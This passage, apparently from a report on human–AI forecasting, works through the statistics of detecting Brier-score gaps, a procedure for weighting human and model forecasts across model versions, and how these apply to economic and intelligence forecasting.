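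To find out whether people still add anything, a team can compare two forecasters, such as the AI alone and the team, on the same questions. For each question it subtracts one Brier score from the other. If these differences have a standard deviation of s, the number of resolved questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the 5% significance level is

questions = (2.8 × s / gap)²

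The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. Suppose s is 0.10, which is about right for two forecasts that differ by 12 or 13 points on events with a true probability of 80%. Detecting a gap of 0.01 then requires (2.8 × 0.10 / 0.01)², or 784 questions, and detecting a gap of 0.02 requires 196.

An office that resolves ten questions a week would need a year and a half to resolve 784. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the Pros answered only 99 of the 297 scored questions. At that rate and three tournaments a year, comparing bots with Pros on 784 questions would take more than two and a half years. The best of Metaculus's own simple bots used three different models in a single year, so a test of that length would outlast several models.

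But a team doesn't need that much certainty to act. It has to choose a weight for tomorrow's forecasts, and the forecaster with the better record so far is usually the better choice. The table uses the same standard deviation of 0.10.

| Questions scored | Gap with an 80% chance of detection | Chance that the better forecaster is ahead, if the true gap is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.056 | 69% |
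| 99 | 0.028 | 84% |
| 297 | 0.016 | 96% |
| 784 | 0.010 | over 99% |

After 99 questions, a team that follows the leader chooses correctly 84% of the time. When it chooses wrongly, it loses only 0.01 per question.

Estimating the best weight is harder than finding out which forecaster is better, because the formula for the weight divides the gap in scores by twice the mean squared difference between the forecasts. With 99 questions, the estimated weight in this example has a standard error of 32 percentage points, so if the human's best weight is really 30%, the estimate could easily be zero or 60%. With 784 questions, the standard error is still 11 points. A team that resets its weights every quarter using only its own results would mostly be responding to noise.

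### A working procedure

The following routine tries to keep the weights current without reacting to every lucky month.

1. Log the human, AI and team forecasts separately, with the date and the version of the model. People enter theirs before they see the AI's.
2. When questions resolve, score all three forecasts by type of question.
3. Set the weights from recent results, but move them only part of the way from a default.
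4. When the model changes, run the old and new versions side by side on questions that are still open.
5. Have people forecast some questions without the model.

The log should sort questions into only a few types. An office with 300 resolved questions a year and ten types would have 30 of each, and could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.05 or more. The log should still separate questions where people had unpublished information from the rest, because people's contribution should last longer where they have such information.

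The default weight can come from public comparisons. Metaculus runs major models with a fixed prompt on most of its open questions and ranks them as the questions resolve (*FutureEval*, 2026), so an office can look up roughly how good its new model is before it has results of its own. Suppose these comparisons suggest a human weight of 20%, and the office counts that estimate as equivalent to 200 of its own questions. If its next 100 questions suggest 60%, the new weight is (200 × 20% + 100 × 60%) / 300, or 33%. The 200 is a judgment call, and an office whose questions are very different from Metaculus's should choose a smaller number.

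The side-by-side run in step 4 is useful before any question resolves, because it shows how far apart the two models' Brier scores could be. On any set of questions, the square roots of two forecasters' Brier scores can't differ by more than the root-mean-square difference between their forecasts. If the old model scores 0.110 and that difference is 2 percentage points, the new model must score between 0.097 and 0.124 on the same questions, and most of the old record still applies. If the difference is 10 points, the range is 0.054 to 0.186, and the office has to start the new model's record almost from nothing.

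The office should also show users the questions where the two versions disagree most, to warn them that the pattern of errors may have changed. Players in the Marvin game had no such warning. The office shouldn't test the new model on questions that have already resolved, since such backtests can overstate its skill.

As the records build up, the office can move people away from forecasting in stages. If the AI has outperformed people on a type of question through two versions and people had no private information, they can stop forecasting it, except for the share they forecast unaided to keep up their skills. If they do have private information, they can report it and let a fixed procedure adjust the AI's forecast. People would still choose the questions and decide what to do about the answers.

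Nobody seems to have tested the whole routine, and the evidence for its parts is uneven:

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Scoring people against a model | The US weather service's western region improved when it did this in 1975, but had no comparison group |
| Weights learned from past results | They helped Alur and colleagues on traded markets and hurt slightly on 76 ForecastBench questions |
| Separate weights by type of question | Byun and Wilder got far larger errors on immigration surveys with weights learned on other topics |
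| Warning users about changes in a model | Bansal and colleagues showed the harm from unannounced changes, but did not test a warning |
| Unaided practice | No direct test with forecasters |

### Economic forecasting

Economists can run most of this routine because statistical offices publish the outcomes. But they have few important questions to forecast. At eight scheduled meetings a year, the Federal Reserve would take 98 years to make 784 interest-rate decisions.

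A central bank or finance ministry could instead pool smaller questions, such as whether monthly inflation will exceed a given figure in each of 30 countries. That would give 360 questions a year, but they would not be independent, since a jump in the price of oil would affect most of them at once. The institution would also have to specify in advance which data release counts, because statistical offices revise their figures.

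The little evidence on how to divide this work, mainly Metaculus's 27 numeric questions from spring 2026, favours giving routine series to the model. Financial analysts' forecasts got worse after they adopted generative AI, according to *Generative AI for Analysts*, so it is risky to give economists a chatbot and let them decide how to use it. Economists should log market prices alongside the other forecasts. If the AI relies on market trackers, as it did in the Financial Times test, an economist who also follows the market could mistake its agreement for independent support.

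### Intelligence assessment

Intelligence analysts face the same shortage of questions, and many of their judgments are too vague to score. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which set analytic standards for US intelligence agencies in 2015, assigns a range of percentages to each expression of likelihood, so that "likely" means 55% to 80%. Someone scoring a "likely" judgment would have to use a single number, such as the midpoint of 67.5%. If the analyst meant 55% or 80%, and that probability was correct, using the midpoint adds about 0.016 to the expected Brier score, more than the 0.01 gap that takes 784 questions to detect. Analysts can keep the wording in the published assessment and enter an exact number in the log.

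An agency could also use the log to estimate how much secret sources improve forecasts. It would compare forecasts from a model that sees only public information with those from an analyst who has access to intercepts or informants. If the analyst scores better over many questions, the secret information probably helps, although some of the gain may come from her own judgment. Having an analyst without that access forecast the same questions would help separate the two effects.

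Some assessments can never be scored, however, because the outcome stays unknown. Nobody may ever learn whether a government hid part of a weapons stockpile, or whether sanctions delayed a missile programme. Warnings can also change the outcomes they predict. If an agency puts the chance of an attack at 70% and the government prevents the attack by reinforcing the border, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49, even if 70% was the right probability at the time.

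Good Judgment's clients also ask about novel scenarios and emerging risks, which can be just as hard to score. Without known outcomes, an agency can't calculate a weight, detect a decline in its analysts' skill or tell whether a new model is better than the last one.

An agency can replace some questions that have no scorable outcome with narrower ones that do. For example, it could replace "Is the leader preparing for war?" with "Will the army call up reservists before June 1?" A model that predicts call-ups and troop movements well may still misjudge intentions, so good scores on the narrower questions are only weak support for trusting it with the broader one. When a question has no outcome to score, the agency has to choose whose judgment to use based on who has seen what evidence, and it should note that it has no track record to support that choice.
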